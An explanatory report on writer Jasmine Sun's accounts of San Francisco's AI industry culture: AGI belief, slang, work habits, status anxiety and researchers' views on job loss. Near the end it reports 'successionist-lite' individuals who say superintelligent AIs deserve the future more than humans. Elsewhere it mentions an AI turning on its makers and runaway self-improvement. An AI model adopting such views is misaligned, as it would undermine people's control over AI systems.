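# Jasmine Sun on San Francisco's AI culture and its belief in AGI

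## Who Jasmine Sun is and what she means by "AGI-pilled"

Jasmine Sun is an independent writer in San Francisco who covers the culture of the artificial intelligence industry. She writes about what the people building AI believe, how they talk, and why they keep going. Many of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work. In local slang, "AGI-pilled" describes someone convinced that machines more cognitively capable than humans are coming soon, after the red pill that wakes the hero of the film *The Matrix*. Sun described what she thinks being AGI-pilled means in an April 2025 essay, and she still broadly stood by her account in early 2026.

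Sun outlines her career in *hi, i'm jasmine!*, her newsletter's introductory page. She earned a sociology degree at Stanford, co-founded Reboot, a nonprofit publication by and for technologists, and worked on AI policy at Mozilla and elsewhere. She then spent four years as a product manager at Substack, the newsletter company, and left in 2025 to write full-time on its platform. She also contributes to The Atlantic and has written for The New York Times, including an opinion piece on the "permanent underclass", a half-joking term for people who would lose all economic leverage once AI can do their work.

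Sun calls her method an "anthropology of disruption". She lives among the people she writes about, goes to their house parties and conferences, and interviews them at length. Dialectic's *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, a podcast interview with notes by its host, Jackson Dahl, describes her as something of a participant observer, a researcher who joins in the life of the people she studies. She pitches editors questions she cannot yet answer, conducts about 25 interviews before she forms a strong opinion, and tells each source at the start that she is not fishing for a quote. Sun finds it absurd that so few journalists live in San Francisco, given the city's wealth and power.

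Sun doesn't identify with any camp, whether AI critics, the pro-tech crowd or effective altruists (a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited resources and worry a good deal about AI). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, she said she tries to reach everyone with a stake in a story. She sometimes also gives a draft to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks whether each group in it would consider the account fair. Claude may not be impartial about stories on Anthropic. A larger problem is that some of Sun's subjects are her friends, and nobody else can check what they tell her off the record.

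### Do a few people decide?

Sun studies beliefs because very few people can build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Companies have offered packages of $100 million to poach these people from one another. She argues that in such a small group, personal and even eccentric convictions become "load bearing", meaning that they help determine what gets built and who may buy it.

She gave two historical cases in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours on 4 June 2026. In the first, Vint Cerf and the other engineers who designed the early internet believed that networks should connect across borders and institutions, so they built it on open protocols, which it still uses. The second is DeepMind, arguably the first serious AGI lab, which was running out of money because it had no product and refused to commercialise. Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund invested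 millions because he thought AGI was possible and wonderful, though his colleague Peter Thiel and many other investors thought the idea was crazy.

Both stories are about beginnings, when little money was at stake and hardly anyone had a reason to object. Both are also about successes, and a fair test would have to include the idealists whose designs went nowhere. DeepMind's later history supports the argument less well. Google made promises about an ethics board and military uses of AI when it bought the company, and Sun herself cites them as an example of executives telling scarce researchers what they want to hear.

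Her present-day example is Anthropic. She says a lab with the best model can act on the principles of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, such as by refusing to sell to Chinese companies despite market pressure to do so. Her argument assumes that one lab is well ahead of the others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195*, a weekly AI newsletter, that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's best model on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. Anthropic was also listing on the stock market that week, which makes Amodei answerable to shareholders.

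Governments can overrule a lab. Eight days after Sun's interview, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, after a sharp market fall, President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Nvidia episode partly supports Sun, since one man strongly influenced a matter important to AI, but he was a president responding to a market. Her argument seems strongest for what gets built in the first place, and weaker once large sums of money and the state are involved.

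### The essay "agi (disambiguation)"

Sun had made a version of the same argument a year earlier in *agi (disambiguation)*, the jasmi.news essay in which she first addressed the word AGI. She wrote that the way everyone talks about AI, including timelines and risk scenarios, came from "50 people", a number she seems not to have meant literally. They belonged to a mostly Bay Area subculture of effective altruists, transhumanists (who want to use technology to overcome human limits) and rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning and long preoccupied with AI).

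The education blogger Stephen Downes dates the essay to 17 April 2025 in a short notice, *AGI (disambiguation)* (2025). In *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, Sun placed it in "maybe April", after she had spent February and March thinking about the subject. Five days after the essay, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) listed Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those expecting AGI, or something like it, within a couple of years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta thought it was at least five to ten years away.

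For her first two years in San Francisco, Sun tried to ignore this talk. She avoided people who described themselves as "building the machine god", and she found slogans such as "Feel the AGI" mystical. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, Ilya Sutskever used to lead that chant around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Then Sun's friends started to become believers. One, who was considering leaving finance for a frontier lab, asked her on a walk whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". Sun already considered the internet and phones a big deal. She started asking for introductions to the "most AGI-pilled person you know", put together a syllabus of forum posts and research papers, and used chatbots daily to learn what they could do. Afterwards she would not call herself a believer, but she had moved towards thinking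 that AI really matters.

Sun first asked people what AGI is, and they could not tell her. A friend thought we would know it when we saw it, as a judge once said of obscenity. An engineer compared the question to asking when aliens will land. So she went through the history.

Sun credits the term "AGI" to Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg in 2002, although the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates it to 1997. Goertzel needed a title for a book and a name for a small community that wanted to set itself apart from "narrow" AI, such as programs that can only play backgammon. In his description, an AGI would have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and would learn to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it.

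A few years later Legg and Marcus Hutter dropped inner life from the definition and described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They expressed this mathematically by adding up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The resulting measure is precise, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, preferred a more practical "employment test", which measures what fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do can be performed acceptably by machines.

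OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI similarly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's agreement with Microsoft needed a definition that a lawyer could check, and The Information reported that it defines AGI as a system that can bring in $100 billion in profits. Sun finds this amusing and unsurprising. Profit also depends on prices, customers and competitors, so a company could in principle reach that figure with a system that Goertzel would not have recognised as general, or build what he wanted and still fall short of it.

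Sun concludes that over half a century, definitions have gradually shifted towards what is measurable and achievable, and away from consciousness, self-improvement and the ability to take on any new task. She notes an exception in François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills and builds visual puzzles to test it. But her own history suggests that the shift was less steady. It begins in 1947 with Alan Turing imagining a machine that could do any job of a "human computer", a person employed to calculate, which already judges a machine by the work it can do. Goertzel's demand for self-understanding therefore looks more like a later departure from that idea than the starting point.

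### Faith, signal and the alien child

Sun concludes that AGI makes more sense through "faith, field-building, and ingroup signaling" than as a technical milestone. She calls it a Schelling point (something people converge on without having to agree on it first) and a shibboleth (a word that shows who belongs). The essay supports the field-building part well, since Goertzel wanted the term for that purpose. The part about faith is harder to establish, because disagreement over the definition of AGI doesn't settle whether it is coming, just as recessions happen even though economists disagree about what counts as one. Sun also sought out the most convinced people she could find. In the comments on jasmi.news, she told a sceptical reader that she had meant to track the views of people who think AGI is achievable, and that several had said to her something like "humans are just information systems,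 right?" That is a debatable premise about minds, but it gives believers a reason for their view as well as a way to show they belong.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) also likened belief in AGI to religion, but more harshly than Sun does, arguing that the myth serves powerful tech companies. Sun is more curious about how it feels to hold the belief.

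In Sun's account, the AGI-pilled believe that we will soon build machines more cognitively capable than ourselves, and that humans will then no longer be the most intelligent species. She writes that many researchers see the project as something like raising "a genius alien child". The child will outgrow its parents, and because it is alien, they can't count on it turning out like them, but they still owe it knowledge and moral guidance. In this comparison, alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside the system) are hard in the way that bringing up a good person is hard, and even good parents can end up with a brilliant, amoral child that turns on them.

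This is why exact milestones matter little to believers. Sun describes "a feeling of existential weight", closer to what expectant parents feel than to an engineer's interest in a test score. The comparison with expectant parents assumes that AGI is coming, which a sceptic would dispute.

### A threshold or a slope

Sun, who once worked at a climate institute in Taipei, takes her main analogy from climate science. The climate has several regional tipping points, and scientists cannot say exactly where they lie, but popular talk suggests a single line, often 1.5 degrees of warming, beyond which catastrophe runs away. People who keep asking whether we have crossed that line swing between complacency and doom while fires and species loss go on. Sun writes that AI has also developed unevenly, having "discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the 'r's in 'strawberry'". She expects its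 benefits, and harms such as security breaches and job loss, to grow unevenly too, whether or not anyone has announced AGI.

She therefore predicted that some company, perhaps an upstart trying to raise money, would declare that it had reached AGI. Everyone would argue about it on Twitter, regulators would take a second look, and the outside world would look much as it did the day before. She suspected that OpenAI had a motive to declare first, since doing so would free it from its agreement with Microsoft, but she also saw that the first company to do so would draw scrutiny and a backlash.

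Smaller declarations of AGI had already been made. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that Microsoft researchers saw "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4 in 2023, and that some prominent computer scientists thought text-generating models had already achieved AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the notes to Preparing for AI's *ARE WE NEARLY THERE YET?*, applied the test for obscenity: "if you know AGI when you see it, then I've seen it". In April 2026, Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* still treated how we would recognize AGI as an open question. Sun's forecast that people would argue about AGI has held up well, but she predicted that a company would declare it, and these claims came from researchers and an economist.

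Sun partly acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. If an AI could improve itself, and each new version could do so faster, there would be a threshold after all, rather than a slow, uneven slope. Rationalists call this runaway "FOOM". In 2025 Sun thought it improbable, though she called the view "pretty weakly held". She argued that AI research takes creativity, collaboration, time and physical resources as well as coding ability, and that institutions restrain even very clever and powerful people. On Galaxy Brain she said the essay had "aged reasonably well" and that progress had challenged the old prediction of a single sudden takeover.

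Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate's newsletter. In November, Mowshowitz said superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress. The lab reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*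 (November 2026).

The two statements conflict less than they seem to if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build its successors. Such help can speed up progress without causing a runaway, which would require each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner, with people no longer holding it back. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls taking humans out of the loop entirely "a big if". Of the bottlenecks Sun listed in 2025, creativity now looks the weakest, because in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Physical resources have held up better as a bottleneck. In October, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one of its new models to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

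## What slang, parties and work habits show

*are you high-agency or an NPC?*, which Sun published in September 2025, five months after her essay on AGI, covers other slang that San Francisco's tech workers were using on Twitter. The city had plenty of money again, and young coders were saying they would "solve hurricanes". Sun thought this confidence was "paper-thin" for most individuals in the industry, and she looked for evidence in their jokes.

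"Humor is a release valve for what you can't say," Sun writes. She takes her method of reading slang and jokes from people who watch China. Most English-language headlines about the country describe its industrial might, but some observers read its internet slang and find young city workers who feel crushed by the same boom. *Tangping* means "lying flat", or dropping out of the race. According to Dialectic's notes, which also list "work smell" and "code farmers", heavy censorship pushes real worry about unemployment into jokes like these. Sun told Shao in *China vs. Silicon Valley* that she likes to start from a small, specific thing and tie it to a bigger trend.

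The comparison with China is loose, because no censor stops people in San Francisco from complaining. They hold back for reasons such as embarrassment or an employer's rules. In June 2026 Sun told Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that some people at AI labs and investment firms had worries they could not voice publicly because their companies restrict what they say.

### Agents and background characters

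"High-agency" is praise for someone who takes initiative and gets around obstacles. Sun writes that cold-emailing your way into a dream job is high-agency, and that quitting that job to become a strawberry farmer is even more so. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, Hall, who wrote a book on the subject, defines agency as the capacity to see and act on "all of the degrees of freedom that life offers".

A few tech elites have talked about agency since the mid-2010s, but the term became popular alongside chatbots. Sun's explanation draws on the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn's idea that people pride themselves on whatever other beings lack. For a long time that was intelligence. Then language models passed the law school admission test and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and people who had always been the clever ones needed something else to be proud of. They could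 still claim agency, because the AI agents of 2025, programs that operate a computer for their user, could "barely share a Google Doc without human intervention". Sun called agency "still a human moat", though she allowed that this could change within two years.

By March 2026, according to Artificial Insights' *Babysitting the Agents*, a Wall Street Journal reporter had noticed people in San Francisco's Dolores Park sitting beside open laptops without typing. They were supervising AI agents that wrote code and stopped working if the laptop was closed. In June, Sun told Truex that coding agents were "really good" and that lots of people no longer wrote code themselves. In December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, using accounts the user connects.

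Sun's essay splits agency into autonomy, the capacity to form goals, and efficacy, the ability and willingness to pursue them. She found AI "sorely lacking in both". AI agents have since gained a great deal of efficacy but less autonomy, because people still choose most of the goals. The advantage people still have over AI is mostly in deciding what is worth doing.

Some writers mock or criticize the idea of agency. In a March 2026 Harper's essay quoted by hsu.cy, Sam Kriss wrote that AIs cannot access "whatever unpleasant childhood experience" makes a person so hungry. The critic Sophie Haigney objected to promoting agency without any values attached. "Dictators are quite high agency," she told keenon in *Agency, Agency, Agency*. Sun likes the idea more than either of them does. According to Dialectic, a house full of Thiel Fellows (young people whom the investor Peter Thiel pays to skip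 or leave college) convinced her that she could be a writer and introduced her to her first funders.

The opposite of an agent is an NPC, or "non-player character", the video-game term for a shopkeeper or villager who only follows a script. In Sun's sketch, the NPC starts the day with Starbucks, has held the same Big Tech job for seven years, spends a 5% raise on a surf trip to Hawaii and "always votes Democrat but doesn't know why". This person is doing well by most standards, but is called an NPC for failing to notice that AGI is coming.

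### The underclass and the closing window

People in San Francisco's AI scene joke that "NPCs" (non-player characters) will end up in the permanent underclass. Sun calls the talk "mostly jokes", but hears in it an assumption that AGI will produce winners and losers instead of plenty for everyone. Even people who build AI don't know whether they will end up "above or below the API", meaning giving orders to the software or taking orders from it. Company leaders promise a "gentle singularity", but Sun more often hears the phrase repeated as a punchline.

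Sun thinks the pessimists have a reasonable argument. People with money can rent more computing power and so more machine labour, while owners who need fewer workers have less reason to share with them. She cites an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on the "intelligence curse", which they model on oil states. A government funded by oil can neglect its people, and one funded by AI might do the same.

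That summer her feed was also full of posts about the "great lock-in", a plan to shut out distractions and work as hard as possible from September to December 2025. Many founders believed they had a narrow window in which AI had made most employees' work obsolete but could not yet start a company. In June 2026, after the lock-in had ended, Sun told Truex that young tech workers still saw "a very small window to still build wealth", and that this was why some chose jobs at AI labs. She also called the underclass "a meme and a hyperbole" and said she didn't think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed in it.

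A weak job market could produce much of the same anxiety. The Indicator from Planet Money's *The new language of AI tech workers*, an NPR podcast episode with Sun, begins with young tech workers struggling to find jobs despite heavy investment in AI. Sun also mentions layoffs. A 23-year-old who jokes about the underclass may be thinking about superintelligence or unanswered job applications, and it is hard to tell which from the joke alone.

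### 996 and the Protestant ethic

The 996 schedule runs from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, for a total of 72 hours. It comes from Chinese tech companies, and a Chinese high court barred employers from compelling it in 2021, the journalist Lora Kelley said on KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*. San Francisco startups began to advertise it in 2025. Sun names Krea and Mercor among the young companies that boast about weekend work and sleeping bags in the office. She doubts many people who claim to work these hours. Chinese 996 involves "bathroom surveillance and ICU trips", she writes, whereas many of its San Francisco followers go out for Greek food and gym classes on company time. She says that anyone whose name she sees on every party invitation isn't really working 996.

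Sun explains the fashion for hard work through the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber described Calvinists who believed that God had already chosen whom to save and that nothing they did could change his choice. Not knowing was hard to bear, so they worked tirelessly and took success in their calling as a sign that God had chosen them. In Sun's version, AGI divides people into "the techno-kings and the techno-peasants", and anxious technologists work as hard as they can to prove that they deserve to be among the kings.

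The Calvinist analogy fits the boasting about long hours better than the reasons people give for working them. Calvinists could not earn salvation by working, but many 996 enthusiasts insist that they are building wealth before AGI arrives, which would make the long hours a means of being saved and not just a sign of it. Sun sees "some truth" in this explanation and in their talk of fierce competition, but she thinks the trend is "mostly just signaling".

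Kelley told KQED that a lot of it is posturing, because tech workers want to show that they deserve their pay after years of layoffs, and founders want investors and recruits to take them seriously. Neither motive requires a belief in AGI. On the same programme Carolyn Chen, who wrote a book about work as religion in Silicon Valley, traced the devotion to work back decades, long before the belief in AGI. Tom Wolfe wrote in 1983 that Robert Noyce, a minister's son who co-founded Intel, had created a congregation more than a company.

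Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, used the timing of employees' takeout and delivery orders on company cards to estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 more people in San Francisco were working weekends. Kharazian found no such rise in New York, Miami or Seattle. Weekend orders don't prove that people work 72-hour weeks, and some employees may just be ordering a free meal. But boasting on Twitter would not by itself produce this pattern, so at least part of the extra work is probably real.

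Some of the pressure also comes from employers. Fortune (2025) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, and cited competition with China as one reason for such schedules. KQED noted that some employers make 996 mandatory or use it to filter applicants. Sun's account leaves out employees who work these hours because their boss requires it, not to prove anything.

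### Taste, saunas and status

If machines supply the skill, somebody still has to decide what to do with it, and San Francisco's AI scene calls this "taste". OpenAI calls the expert users who judge its models "high-taste testers". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that taste makes venture capital the one job AI can't automate. Sun disagrees. She argues that good judgement looks effortless because it rests on something like 10,000 hours of practice, and that AI may soon have better taste than most people because it trains on the results of that practice. She sees the "Taste Guy" as the old "Idea Guy", who expects others to do the work.

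Startups try to prove their taste by hiring "storytellers" and documentary filmmakers, and by throwing parties. Sun describes lavish parties with dress codes, and soirées with online waitlists, enforced gender ratios and a ban on talking about work. She notices that the people who talk most about taste seem the most worried about social rules.

At a Russian sauna, in steam too thick to see faces, Sun overhears a debate about buying GPUs, the chips that run AI. In the hot tub, a young man asks whether anyone is really making these crazy AI salaries, and his friend says he thinks one person, whose name Sun blanks out, is worth $300 million. Elsewhere, a venture capitalist tells her she is "lower class" for earning $180,000 a year, then complains that he gets invited to weekends in Greek villas but can't afford to host them. At a book club, a young man confesses that his OpenAI bonus will be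 only $300,000 because he missed the $1 million tier.

Sun's explanation is that once everyone can meet their basic needs, "money dissolves into pure status competition". Past a certain point, more income mainly buys rank, which depends on how much the people around you have. An engineer on a big salary feels poor because he shares saunas and coffee shops with early lab employees who never need to work again. Giving everyone a raise wouldn't help, because their ranks would stay the same. People still use money to measure their status, and each of her stories centers on a specific sum.

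New York Magazine's *The AI Kids Take San Francisco* quotes someone with much less money who makes a similar point. This person, whose food and room are taken care of, values meeting "all these cool people" and says, "It's all social capital." The magazine found its subjects in the kind of shared buildings that outsiders often associate with the AI scene. Sun has written little about group houses.

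People in this position may still fear an underclass because their comfort depends on salaries that they expect AI to take away. Sun's "everyone" covers only her own circles, as she partly acknowledges by mentioning the people who live in RVs. The Irish Times' *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’* (2026) describes rising rents and widening social divides in the same city.

Talking about politics lowers a person's status as well. Sun heard nobody discuss immigration raids, Gaza or the Epstein files, though people did talk about housing and skilled-worker visas. At one right-leaning happy hour, a man urged the audience to move to Washington and contribute their computer skills, as if Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive there had never happened. She can't tell whether the silence comes from "disinterest or superstition or a sense of invincibility".

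Sun takes jokes about the underclass as a sign of fear, and suspects that silence about politics may be one too. If both talk and silence can count as signs of fear, it is hard to say what evidence would show that people aren't afraid.

The silence about politics is also more typical of parties than of the industry as a whole. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR's *Why the 996 schedule is capturing the interest of Silicon Valley leadership* (2025) that many prominent tech figures, including Musk, had become openly political and vocal in support of Donald Trump. Sun told Shao that defence companies such as Palantir, which Stanford students had shunned when she was on campus, had become some of the most sought-after employers there.

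### Why "doomer" is an insult

Sun puts the "decel" and the "doomer" at the bottom of the social order. Both are insults for people who fear catastrophe from AI or want to slow it down. She admires how "decel" makes "decelerationist" sound like "incel". A related insult is "low-T", for low testosterone, which she says she doesn't fully understand yet. "Doomer" has spread furthest. Lobbyists for Nvidia used it against people who favour export controls, and in August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

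According to Sun, Silicon Valley's rival factions agree that technology drives historical progress, that brilliant individuals need freedom from collective control, and that markets are the best way to find out what works. Doomers doubt all of this and ask bureaucrats to step in. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Sun imagined accelerationists replying that doomers would never have allowed the Industrial Revolution and would still be peasants.

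In that June 2026 interview, she also narrowed her 2025 claim that being a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". She said this applied mostly to startup founders and venture capitalists, who with the companies around them still make up most of the tech industry. It is less true inside the AI labs, because plenty of doomers work there. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers behind the biggest breakthroughs are among those warning about AI's dangers, which gives safety work prestige among technical people. The labs also have a business reason to care about safety, since an AI that doesn't do what its makers intend is hard to sell.

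Sun sees a rise in "vice signaling" among founders, who show off how little they care about seeming good. Her examples are Mechanize, a startup that promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". Kriss visited Cluely's founder, Roy Lee, for the Harper's essay and summed up the product as "a piece of software that told people what to do". Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* repeats the line. An outrageous slogan is also cheap advertising, so it is weak evidence of what a founder believes.

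Sun worries that if caution looks embarrassing, impressionable young newcomers will avoid safety work they might otherwise have chosen. But she also describes technical safety research at the labs as well funded and respected, which weakens her argument. The insult probably does more harm in Washington, where she says Sacks and Andreessen have linked AI safety with "woke" regulation. Journalists also use it to mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously, accusing them of falling for the companies' hype.

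### The same city in other reports

Other writers found a similar mood a year later. In *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, Oreskovic (2026) describes humanoid robots fighting in a former mattress showroom, billboards reading "stop hiring humans", and a company reportedly paying people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs. Oreskovic, who edits Fortune's tech coverage, finds it harder and harder to tell Silicon Valley from a satire of it.

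Redford (2026), in *The great vibes divergence*, mentions 996, founder mode and the permanent underclass in one sentence about San Francisco. Redford writes that coders are "supposedly" living this way, so the sentence is better evidence of the city's reputation than of its habits. The essay is mainly about Oakland, one train stop across the bay, where people know about the boom "in only the abstract". The two cities shared the last two tech booms but not this one, so the culture Sun describes is very local.

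The parties look less glamorous in these accounts than in Sun's. Jewell (2026), in *I went to the ‘existential hope’ gala and left hungry*, got into a startup gala because the organisers needed seat fillers, and found no alcohol there. According to Gazetteer SF's *The hottest club at Tech Week is a line* (2026), the most popular place at October's Tech Week was a queue, with promotional coffee and free credits for using AI models. Sun may have gone to better parties, or the waitlists may have made the parties sound better than they were.

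In *At SF Tech Week, a vibe check*, Ruwitch (2026) reported a different worry. People were excited about AI but concerned about when the boom might end, whereas the underclass joke is about AI succeeding too well. Some people may hold both fears, and overheard remarks and memes can't show how many hold either one. Sun found much of her slang in an algorithmic Twitter feed, and the $300 million figure in the hot tub story was one man's guess about someone else's wealth. Walk (2025) responded to her essay in *It might not be true, but it is real*, roughly making the point that a joke can express a real feeling and still be a poor forecast.

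These witnesses may not all be independent. Writers who come looking for the AI scene tend to visit the same few places and quote the same billboard. The blogger Scott Alexander, who appears in Kriss's essay, parodied the genre in "Every Magazine Piece On The SF AI Scene". The extract in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 434* opens on a chilly day in a "group house", which the narrator explains is a house where several people live.

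## What AI researchers told her in interviews

For a personal project, Sun interviewed researchers at the frontier labs for an hour each, asking how AI would change the world and how hopeful they were. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers, and all spoke off the record. She interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy people for *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), an essay The New York Times published on 30 April. The essay took her two and a half months, Sun (2026) writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, a follow-up in her newsletter.

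Sun's essay is easier to check than her private talks with researchers, because many of the people it quotes are named and could object if she misquoted them. Readers have only her summary of the private talks, and she didn't tell 80,000 Hours how many she held. She met researchers through her own circles instead of drawing a sample, so she was less likely to reach those who distrust journalists or never go to parties.

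Sun writes in the essay that people in the industry were gloomier about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Employers' rules and company shares give them good reasons to sound cheerful in public. But they may also exaggerate their gloom in private, because people exaggerate among friends too, and predicting that their own work will upend the economy makes it sound important.

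### Advice for a 17-year-old

In the private talks, Sun asked researchers what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old from any American state who gets Bs, isn't a brilliant coder and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, said they had no idea. They didn't think many jobs would be left for someone like that.

Asking researchers how they would advise a 17-year-old works well because it turns an economic forecast into advice for one person, and because they can't recommend their own route of becoming very good at building AI. But many adults would struggle to answer, including some who have never heard of AGI, and Sun doesn't mention asking teachers or accountants for comparison. The researchers' reasons are more informative than their lack of advice. They disagreed about whether an underclass would be permanent, and some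 thought AI would eventually create more jobs than ever, but the vast majority expected mass job losses within a few years.

### The argument of the Times essay

Most people Sun knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed", she writes at the start of the essay, which New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) cites as "The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night". They expect advanced AI to bring enormous growth and scientific discoveries, but also to displace millions of workers and move wealth and power to AI companies and people who already own capital.

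The jokes about a permanent underclass describe the extreme version, in which everyone is stuck in their current class once AI and robots can replace human labour entirely. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford, said his peers see this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun says most economists and AI experts don't expect this extreme version to happen, but she takes the idea seriously because it indicates how much harm AI companies will tolerate on the way to AGI.

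Her explanation of how the harm would happen starts with benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models. OpenAI's GDPVal covers tasks from 44 occupations, including real estate broker and news analyst. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads frontier evaluations at OpenAI, told Sun that no model matched human experts when it released the test, and that within months OpenAI's models were beating professionals over 80% of the time. Researchers want high scores, so a test built from people's jobs pushes them towards building replacements for those people.

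Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the staff of the payments company Block and said coding agents had made a different kind of company possible. Block's shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same. If Hitzig is right, companies can cut jobs before AI is able to do the work, and an executive's announcement is poor evidence that AI has taken it over.

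Economists disagree about AI's long-run effect on jobs. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on AI's effects on society, suggests that no job is safe in the long run once AI outperforms people at everything. David Autor of MIT expects new industries to appear, as they have before. Whichever of them is right, Sun argues that even limited automation will break the career ladder for millions of people, and that employment is already falling for young workers in exposed occupations such as software engineering and customer service. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey reminded her that the "short run" of economic adjustment can last a lifetime.

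Sun calls an underclass "a policy choice" and wants a safety net and a plan for displaced workers before the losses arrive. She doesn't set out a detailed programme. The essay is more precise about what the companies had failed to commit to by that spring:

- OpenAI had published a paper proposing a 32-hour week, higher taxes on capital gains and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which legislation the company supported, a spokesperson gave no specific examples.
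- At Anthropic, the co-founder Jack Clark hoped that AI would pay for many more and much better-paid jobs in teaching and nursing. Sun asked whether the Anthropic Institute would lobby for redistribution, and Clark called policy advocacy "the end of a very, very long chain of work".

She also reports, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane and his team gave low priority to research that might make the company look bad. Lehane told her he wanted economists to inform policy rather than do "niche" academic work. Both accounts could be true of the same decisions.

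Sun told 80,000 Hours that when American factories automated in the twentieth century, most had unions, which could ask for safer work and higher wages in return for accepting the machines. She said most white-collar workers today have no one to bargain for them. She thinks this is why people express anger about AI through online campaigns, protests against data centres and sometimes violence.

### The future they hope for

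Sun said she probably wouldn't build a technology that she expected to displace millions of workers and that had, say, a 10% chance of killing everybody. She described those odds as "not an uncommon belief" at the labs, so she asked researchers why they were building AI.

Their most common answer was that the world would be far better if AI went well. AGI would cure all diseases, and perhaps death. Machines would make goods so cheap that nobody would worry about paying for a house. People could live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and spend their time with friends and family instead of doing demeaning work. Sun thinks this vision genuinely inspires them. It also makes delay look harmful, because people will die of diseases that an earlier AGI might have cured.

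Much of the public doesn't want the same things. In February 2026, Sun watched the Democratic pollster David Shor present survey results to AI workers in a converted San Francisco warehouse. Basic income was unpopular, while a federal job guarantee did much better. Shor was helping to raise money for a campaign about AI and job losses, so he had a reason to stress that 72% of voters worried about AI driving down wages. He had less reason to play down support for basic income, which many people in the AI industry like.

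Sun concludes that most Americans want to work, even if they would like fewer hours, and that many don't want to live forever. She blames the fact that people in the AI community mostly talk to each other. For years the labs also aimed their messages at investors and recruits, who found talk of enormous risks and powers exciting, and the public eventually heard it too.

Her polling evidence is less damaging to the medical part of the vision, since cures for disease are among the uses of AI that voters like best. But voters doubt that the cures are coming, and Sun told 80,000 Hours that people keep asking her where the cures are. Voters also seem to object to being supported without being needed. This is close to Sun's own worry about people losing their economic leverage, because someone who lives on a basic income instead of a wage can't go on strike.

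A few people Sun has met don't much mind whether the future suits humans. She calls their views "successionist-lite", after the idea that AI should succeed humanity as the dominant species. At a conference workshop, one man told her that everyone else was worried about humans after AGI, but he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By monkeys he meant people, and he thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more.

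On a walk, another man suggested that people without work might end up in headsets, happily watching AI-generated entertainment. He compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its user any pleasure they want, though Nozick invented it to argue that people care about more than pleasure. When Sun asked whether that was a world we want, the man said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

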